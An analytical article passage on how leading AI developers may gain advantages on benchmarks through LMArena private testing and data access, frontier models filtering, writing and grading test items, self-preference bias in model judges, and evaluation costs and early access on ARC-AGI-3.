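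Variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and s is 10, the winner will score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points reflect a better model and nine are luck. The inflation from luck shrinks after release, because a model that did well by chance in private testing is unlikely to be as lucky with new voters. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 from the private test removes about half of the inflation.

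The other 36 points persist, but they measure only how well the model wins votes on this site. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some benchmarks. Their scores were 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Noise could explain part of that gap too, but a developer that sees such a result knows which variant to release for a high rank, while a rival that enters only one model has to guess which of its variants would score higher.

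### How the largest developers collected the most prompts

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose open model runs on another company's servers may have to ask LMArena for the data. A 2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, offered samples of up to 20% of the votes from a private test.

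Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models played:

| Developers | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| All 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A fully open-source model also has a licence with few restrictions. Each prompt goes to two models, so two developers can receive the same prompt and these shares can overlap.

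The site's choice of which models to show contributed to the imbalance. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of all battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. Entering more variants also increased a developer's share of the prompts. Cohere's rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

The site's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had effectively removed by almost never showing them. It had removed a modestly higher share of open models (about 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source) than of proprietary ones (80%). Singh and colleagues also report that open models made up 64% of the removals, but their own rates and model counts imply about 53%, and open models were 51% of the total to begin with.

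Removing a model stops the flow of data to its developer and can also make the model's old score misleading. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site before Russian prompts became common would keep a score that understates its ability. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task, and removing one halfway through changed the final ranking. They chose the strengths themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it affects the real leaderboard.

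### Whether Arena data helps a model win

To test whether more Arena data improves a model's results, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, and the only difference was how many came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, languages, maths and code.

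The copies then answered the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed test that the site's researchers had made from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies were also tested on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to check for wider improvement.

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
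| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30%. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training hadn't made the model better at everything.

It's harder to say what improved. ArenaHard rankings usually match Arena rankings closely, but the experiment used no human votes, and a model can learn a style that GPT-4o rates highly without pleasing people as much. The experiment also didn't compare Arena data with the same amount of ordinary chat data from another source, so some of the gain may have come from practising open-ended conversation, which a developer could do without Arena data. Each mixture had only one training run, on a small model, and a leading lab that already has hundreds of millions of chat users might gain much less. On the other hand, the researchers didn't try to find the best mixture,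 and they think some labs have five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used.

Repeated prompts give developers a narrower advantage. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer that saved one month's prompts had therefore already seen a small part of the next month's test. Since July 2025, the site has limited how often its most common prompts count, which removes around 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

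### LMArena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies that the paper said the site favoured. They disclosed this and explained that the study began after Cohere noticed its own model appearing less often than proprietary ones. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to check how they framed their results. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of those results.

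LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. The 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Including them brings the paper's figure to 38.6%, close to LMArena's. Either way, Google and OpenAI received large shares.

**The gain from private testing.** LMArena said a claimed boost of 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena has the stronger argument, since the table above gives 14 points for the same case. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

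LMArena added that any larger boost must come from real improvement, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is fair if Arena votes measure what users want, but it doesn't address the complaint that some developers could use this help much more than others.

Singh and colleagues used identical copies of a model to show that noise alone can change a model's rank. LMArena responded that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the result is not evidence that the site scores the same model inconsistently. This is correct, but it does not contradict the paper's point about rank.

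LMArena said that any developer could enter as many private models as it liked, if the site had room, and that large labs entered more because they make more. It said it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, at least four of Cohere's models were apparently part of the study, and Cohere says it had never tested privately before.

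LMArena pointed out that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old version did not. Large labs could have learned of this option by asking LMArena or through regular contact with its staff, while a university group reading the rules might not have realised that it existed.

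LMArena said that the training experiment's gain on 500 fixed prompts, scored by a model judge, is not the same as a gain on Chatbot Arena. This is a valid criticism of the experiment's headline figure, a 112% improvement.

LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 Meta models, and it confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable way to run a free website, but it also gives highly ranked developers more data, which can help them keep their rank.

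### How the advantage carries over to later tests

ArenaHard takes its 500 prompts from an earlier benchmark, Arena. Users had already sent each prompt to at least one model on the Arena site before it became a test item, so some developers may have had copies on their servers. Even without those exact prompts, a developer with a large store of Arena conversations has training data from the same users.

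Those users aren't typical of the public. About a quarter write software for a living, according to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A new test made from these prompts reflects the same mix of interests, so a developer that has tuned its models for Arena users starts with an advantage.

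In November 2025 the site introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models separately on the most demanding 5.5% of users' prompts, and added eight leaderboards for fields such as medicine and law. These rankings draw on the same visitors as before, but they use new votes, so memorising old prompts is less useful than it would be on ArenaHard.

Agent Arena, which followed in June 2026, ranks models partly by what users do while an AI agent works for them, such as downloading a file or correcting a mistake. One of its measures, steerability, originally tested whether a model fixed an error after the user pointed it out. On 30 September, Arena changed the measure to also reward models for needing fewer corrections. Arena wrote in its changelog that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score "didn't capture that advantage".

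Arena changed a scoring rule and expected the change to help the leading models. It had a good reason, since an assistant that gets things right the first time is more useful than one that makes a mistake and then apologises well. Arena doesn't report that any lab asked for the change. It promised to publish earlier scores recalculated under the new method, which will let outsiders see who gained.

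Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena found that voters tended to favour a model from the company whose model they had just been using, so it adjusted the ratings to cancel this out. Without the adjustment, companies whose models people already chose for chatting would have gained points for their popularity.

### What has changed in the rules

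*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. The middle column below lists them, and the last column gives Arena's rules as of October 2026, from its policy *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Subject | What Singh and colleagues wanted | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn scores | Publish the score of every variant | Developers can withdraw unreleased models and receive their results privately |
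| Private variants | A public limit, such as three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated limit |
| Removals | Equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choice of battles | Favour models whose scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| Retired models | A complete public list | A public list, which began in June 2025 |

Arena has also made private testing less useful for inflating a score. Since September 2025, it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. It had first proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only when a developer had tested more than 10 models at once. The final rule covers every privately tested model but has no stated vote threshold. A developer that publishes an early score must now confirm in writing that it will release the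 same model, which prevents a repeat of what Meta did with Llama 4.

In July 2025, the site began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. This helps keep the ratings fair even if the site shows some models more than others, but the developers of those models still receive the prompts from the extra battles.

Arena's rules on how often it shows each model have become less clear. The April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The current version omits this phrase but still allows adjustments for the "overall user experience", so the practice may well continue. Up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model, and Arena gives the developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

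Arena may have become less open about its votes. In its 2025 policy, it promised to release 100% of the votes behind the public leaderboard. In both 2026 versions, it says that it releases "a fraction" of its data and that anyone can use this data to audit the rankings, but it doesn't repeat the promise.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the largest labs' advantages may have built up through a series of concessions, but they don't document any lab asking for one. The best-documented outside pressure came from Cohere, which complained in late 2024. Its researchers believe those complaints helped prompt a public statement of the site's rules. The leading developers clearly benefited from how the site worked, but there is much less evidence that they influenced its design.

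### Arena's investors and customers

Labs could have more influence now that they can be customers. The original project relied on grants and donations, including some from Google's data-science platform Kaggle, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Since then, investors have put in $450 million:

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments | Not stated |
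| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis and UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

Details of the first two funding rounds come from the market-research firm Sacra, and details of the third come from HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UC Investments manages money for the University of California, where the project began.

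In September 2025 Arena started selling a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, more than triple the rate in December, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so a dissatisfied lab could cut its spending quickly.

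The investor Felicis wrote that "the world's leading model developers" use the service but didn't name them. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2025) names OpenAI, Google and xAI as users of the site in *Investing in LMArena*, but doesn't say that they pay. How much of the revenue comes from the top few labs is therefore unknown. The share matters because a company with a thousand small customers can risk annoying Google much more easily than one that gets a third of its income from Google.

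Angelopoulos describes the public leaderboard as a charity, separate from the paid business, and says companies can't pay to get a model on or off it. The published rules don't contradict this, but they contain nothing about the paid service, so they leave open whether paying labs get more private tests, or more data from them, than other labs. When private testing slots run short, Arena has to decide who gets them, and some of the labs asking may be paying customers.

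## When leading models help build and grade the test

Arena deals with AI labs directly, as entrants and sometimes as customers. A lab can also affect a benchmark without any contact with the benchmark's makers, because they may use the lab's model as a tool. They might keep only the draft questions the model fails, have it write questions or simulate a customer, or ask it to grade other models' answers. Makers tend to pick a leading model for these jobs because it's the most capable one available, so incumbents' models often help build the tests that will rank them.

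### Keeping the questions that current models fail

SuperGLUE is an early example. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) designed this set of language tasks to replace GLUE, a test on which the best system had scored 88.4 and people without special training 87.1. They asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected some over licences or awkward formats, then ran a system based on Google's BERT model on the rest. They dropped any task that was too easy for that system or too hard for people without extensive training. The final eight tasks were six of the proposals and the two hardest tasks from GLUE.

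Choosing whole tasks is a fairly coarse way to filter. Later benchmark makers filtered individual questions, which ties a test much more closely to the mistakes of particular models.

OpenAI used its own models to help build SimpleQA, its test of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain that question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project all four were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end OpenAI replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. This filter is weak, because even if each model had an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still pass 59% of the time.

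Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) filters its questions more strictly. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), contributors first had to try each question on several frontier models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which then went to human reviewers.

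A filter like this also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key. Models that answer those 30 correctly are marked wrong, so all 30 get through. If about 190 drafts pass in total, roughly HLE's rate, nearly one in six is faulty. Human reviewers then have to catch the errors, and HLE's reviewers may have missed many. The research group FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

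### What a filter does to equally good models

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A is the current leader's model, and a new benchmark includes only the 400 questions that A fails. B has much the same weaknesses as A and gets 120 of the 400 right. C's errors are independent of A's, so it still gets 60% right, or 240.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 400 that A fails |
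|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

The three models are equally good on the original questions, but A and C score 60 points apart on the new benchmark. The leader's score drops the most, and B loses half its score because it resembles the leader.

Real filters are less extreme, but the best study of the question found the same pattern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model, and no model ever rose. (The weakest models were already near the bottom,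 so they had little room to fall.)

The filtering also made the rest of the ranking less stable. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% on the questions that the strongest filter left. With the scores so close together, a few questions could change the models' order. Strong filters also kept a larger share of the questions whose answers people disagreed about.

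These models were small by current standards, and the procedure differs from asking a chatbot a question and seeing whether it fails. Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a dataset built more like HLE, for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large, the model they had to fool in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds. Only two of the models compared had been targets, so this evidence is more limited.

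OpenAI was aware of the risk with SimpleQA and tested Anthropic's models as a check, since Claude should have found the questions easy if they were hard only for GPT-4. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and the best Claude model 28.9%, which Wei and colleagues took as a sign that the test was hard for leading models generally. But Claude left 35% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and was right more often when it did answer (44.5% against 38.0%). The check rules out an extreme bias against OpenAI's models but not a moderate one, because GPT-4o might have led by more on unfiltered questions.

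Filtering with a weaker model can create a different problem: a stronger model may still guess the answers to the items that remain. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, without the question, and removed every item it could usually guess. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku guessed 20.4% correctly, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% without seeing the questions.

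Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did clearly better than chance after a correction for their tendency to favour certain positions. The remaining models gained at most about three points. The filter was meant to remove guessable items, not hard ones, but it left a shortcut that mainly the strongest models could use. A benchmark maker who can afford only a cheap filter may therefore unintentionally help the leading models.

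### Whether the filter model's maker catches up

A's developer may easily recover the points it lost to filtering. Suppose it releases a new version that still answers 600 of the 1,000 questions but makes some different mistakes, so it gets 120 of A's old failures right. Its score on the filtered benchmark rises from 0% to 30%, although it's no better overall. C's developer would get no such gain from an equally good new version with independent errors, so A's developer can advertise the fastest progress even though it lost the most at launch.

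HLE's results include a small version of this effect. At launch, models still scored from 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 13.4% (o3-mini), and *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes the non-zero scores to randomness in models' answers. It warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

OpenAI's results suggest that any handicap is temporary. On SimpleQA, its newer o1-preview scored 42.7%, the highest result at launch. OpenAI also filtered BrowseComp, its web-search test, against its own products. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's makers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve the questions. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the listed scores on BrowseComp by July 2026. OpenAI may have improved faster than its rivals, or its newer models may have gained from making different mistakes than the older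 ones. To find out which, someone would have to score old and new models on the discarded questions as well.

A filter's effects can also carry over to a benchmark's successor. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong answers and balancing the topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version, ahead of GPT-5. That result invites suspicion because Google controlled the redesign. Some of the lead could also come from the original filter, because OpenAI had chosen the questions to be hard for its own older models. GPT-5 is a much later model, though, and may have lost most of that disadvantage.

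### Models that write questions or play the user

A model seems to benefit from writing the test questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each to write 200 texts in each of four less common languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first on its own test.

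The researchers also had an independent program grade the translations, to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. The table shows how many places higher each of the three models ranked on its own test than it did on average on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
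| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from writing the texts, while most of Claude's came from grading. Xu and colleagues think models do better on their own texts because each repeats its own phrases and patterns, even when the prompt asks for variety. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts contained long stretches of repetition, and Gemini translated such texts better than its rivals did. Choosing a more varied set of texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The effect is probably smaller in English, where models write more varied text. The researchers couldn't measure it well in common languages because all the translations were nearly perfect.

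Human-written benchmarks can also contain a little of a model's writing. For instance, OpenAI used ChatGPT to tidy the grammar of SimpleQA's questions, although this gives a model much less influence over the questions than writing them from scratch would.

In tests of AI agents, a model often plays the customer. τ-bench, a widely used example, gives an agent access to a shop's or an airline's records and a set of company rules. A second model talks to the agent as the customer, with private instructions such as to return an order or change a flight. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the records end up exactly as they should and it has told the customer everything the task requires.

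An agent's score can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and found that changing only the customer model shifted the average score by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a guide to training an open model, reports a larger difference on a later version, τ²-bench. GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight agent, scored 57.0% on shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5.

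Rankings changed less than scores. In the *Rufus-Air* tests, the four agents ranked in the same order on telecom tasks with all three customers. An easier customer can raise every agent's score by a similar amount, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare but doesn't necessarily favour the developer of the customer model.

None of this establishes whether a company's agent does better with a customer from the same company. The *Rufus-Air* comparison had four agents, none from Anthropic. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as its standard customer because it distorted results least among the models tried. GLM-5.2 is also the highest-scoring open-weight agent on *J-tau*, which could be favouritism, but it may just be the best open-weight model for both jobs. Testing each lab's agent with each lab's customer would help to settle this.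 For now, using a model as the customer could help or hurt its developer, whereas using it to write the questions probably helps.

### Models that grade their rivals

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Researchers reported it soon after they began using chatbots as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) credits a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues with finding that judges favoured their own answers, longer answers, and answers in certain positions. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

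A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they're good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models as judges on tasks with known answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. Unjustified self-preference was worst on questions the judge couldn't answer itself.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for much of what remains. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with an equally wrong answer from another model. On one set of open-ended questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 32.7%, so only 4.9 points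 looked like self-preference.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. The remaining 10.4% was spread unevenly. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured itself by 23 points on MMLU, though that figure comes from only 58 questions. Most of the judges were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the leading models that benchmark makers now prefer.

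Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges. For programming problems, they asked each judge whether a piece of code would pass a given test, then compared its verdict with what happened when the code ran. They calculated how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed code, and divided this by how often it wrongly passed failed code from unrelated models:

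ratio = (false passes for own failures, %) / (false passes for unrelated models' failures, %)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers also measured how many points each judge added to its own score on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, after adjusting for how generously it graded in general.

| Judge | Ratio on programming tests | Points added to own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
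| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | 10.9 |

GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and made very few mistakes about other models' code. If it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 10% of its own. But the difference in difficulty between GPT-5's failures and other models' can't fully explain the ratio, because it was still about 14 among the code that was hardest to judge.

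The HealthBench figures are more useful for judging the effect on a leaderboard, since a bonus of 4.6 points could easily decide which of two leading models comes first. These figures are less certain, though. HealthBench has no answer key for tone or clarity, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. Three of the judges in the table (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick) were among those five, so their own votes counted towards the majority. The bias also isn't universal, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-5 a slightly larger bonus (1.9 points) than it gave itself.

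A judge may also favour other models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model grading its own. Qwen's judge preferred Qwen's answers to other families' answers by 16 points, but that figure is a misleading measure of favouritism because Qwen's answers were also the best. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from Qwen's judge and 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. Every family had such a gap, which ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7.

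That average barely changed when the researchers controlled for quality, including by using human ratings. It's also large compared with the gaps on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking where the median difference between neighbours in the top ten was about 1.1 points. Part of the bias comes from a preference for familiar text, since judges tended to favour answers they found easier to predict.

The two best estimates of self-preference differ but are compatible. The average bias shrinks a lot with a good control, but some current judges, including GPT-5, still have a bias big enough to matter. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that several leading models are good at telling answers apart but still favour their own. On balance, grading helps the developer that supplies the judge, though the amount varies widely between models.

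The risk of favouritism also depends on what the judge has to decide. SimpleQA uses ChatGPT as its grader, HLE launched with OpenAI's o3-mini, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) ran HLE with GPT-5 as the judge. In both tests the judge only checks whether an answer matches a known one. OpenAI's staff read 300 of ChatGPT's SimpleQA grades and disagreed with two, so there's little room for favouritism. Using a single lab's judge is a much bigger concern on open-ended tests such as HealthBench.

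### Several filters, mixed panels and human checks

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with a varied set of models instead of one. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this. Its makers started with 599 tasks, which were too easy for the leading models. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the tasks and kept the groups with the lowest average scores across the three models, so no single lab's mistakes determined the selection.

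In the earlier example, the makers could build one set from each model's failures and average the scores over the three sets. If B's errors are also independent of C's, A and B would each score 30% and C would score 40%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 10, and C still leads because its mistakes are the most unusual. However, an equally good model D that was not used in the filtering, and whose errors were independent of the others', would score 60%. Filtering with several models treats the leaders more equally, but it can give an undeserved lead to a developer outside the group.

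A mixed panel of judges reduces the advantage any one lab gets from judging its own model. Suppose judges from five labs each add four points to their own lab's model, and the final score is their average. Each of the five labs gains 0.8 points, and a sixth lab gains nothing. That's far better than one lab gaining four points, but it leaves smaller developers slightly behind. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Still, Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of head-to-head results, compared with a panel balanced by family.

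Benchmark makers could leave each lab's judge out when grading that lab's models, but different models would then face different panels, some stricter than others. They could also rewrite all the answers in one style before grading, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found helpful. Asking judges to reason for longer is less dependable. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced the harmful bias, while Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on an instruction-following test. Where a program can check the answers, as with code, using it instead of a judge avoids the problem.

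*Silencer* (2025) compares model-written tests with human-written benchmarks to show when a model does unusually well on its own questions. Researchers can also check simulated customers against real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had real people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks while keeping the agent and scoring the same. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions. It gave τ²-bench's GPT-4.1 customer 59 out of 100 for realism, while the best simulated user got 70.

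Human graders have limits too. In the Awuni study, two trained researchers independently compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 266. A small sample of human grades can reveal that a judge gives its own lab ten extra points, but detecting a two-point advantage would require a much larger sample.

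## Compute, early access and the test set-up

Even a benchmark with fair questions and grading needs someone to run the models, and testing a leading model can cost more than a small non-profit can easily afford. Labs can help pay for testing and provide early access to their models. They can also argue about the harness, which sometimes affects the results more than the choice of model does. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games, has the best public record of labs' involvement in these areas.

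### What one evaluation costs

Agents take many steps, and at each step the model usually has to read a record of the earlier ones. Evaluators also want to try several settings for reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it acts), and ideally they would repeat every run to see how much luck affects the score.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts the average cost per task in the firm's Intelligence Index at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting and $1.99 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon used more than twice as many output tokens (the word fragments that models write and developers charge for), but Google was selling it at half price. At full price, Argon would have averaged $3.98 per task.

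ARC-AGI-3 is far more expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of 12 runs, at six effort settings on each of two harnesses. The table rounds the costs to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
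| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total, more than three times what Google donated to the foundation. Each of the 55 hidden games cost about $475 at maximum effort on the standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

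Astra cost the least to test at its highest reasoning setting. This is probably because a model that reasons less makes more bad moves and so needs more moves in total, each of which is a paid request. An evaluator therefore can't count on saving money by choosing a lower setting.

Each figure comes from a single run, because ARC Prize doesn't average its scores. On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether that difference reflects the model or chance. Running all 12 tests five times would have cost about $1.8 million.

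### What evaluators accept from labs

ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of each run at $10,000, and all 12 Astra runs exceeded that cap. The policy now links to the Astra results, so the foundation has revised it since those runs, but it still includes the cap and lists no exceptions. In July, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

The costs in the table are at retail prices, so ARC Prize may have paid much less. Under its policy, it can accept free credits from labs and promises to disclose them, but it doesn't say in its Astra post who paid for the runs.

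Under the policy, credits, like donations, are not supposed to buy influence. The foundation signs confidentiality agreements where they apply (Epoch AI signed none for its paid test of Grok 4), and every provider has to agree not to keep the test data. The foundation publishes a score within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public, or within 30 days of the model's release if it isn't, and a sponsor can't impose a longer delay.

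The 30-day deadline never starts to run if a lab gets a poor score for an unreleased model and then never releases it. ARC Prize says its tests aren't a development tool and labs shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback, which limits how often this can happen. Still, readers can't tell how many scores have stayed private, much as they couldn't with Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena.

Early access may matter more than credits, because an evaluator can publish on launch day only if the lab gives it access to the model beforehand. Artificial Analysis scored Argon when only selected users had the model, and ARC Prize published its Astra results on the day OpenAI launched it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describing the result as a big leap and effectively on a par with humans on the benchmark.

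Both sides gain from this, and an evaluator that annoyed a lab could lose early access to its next model and have to publish results after most people had stopped paying attention. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have given in to that pressure in the Astra case. It published the much lower standard score alongside the high one, and wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence).

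### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player must work out both the rules and the aim. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 more that the foundation keeps for its competition.

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

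level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

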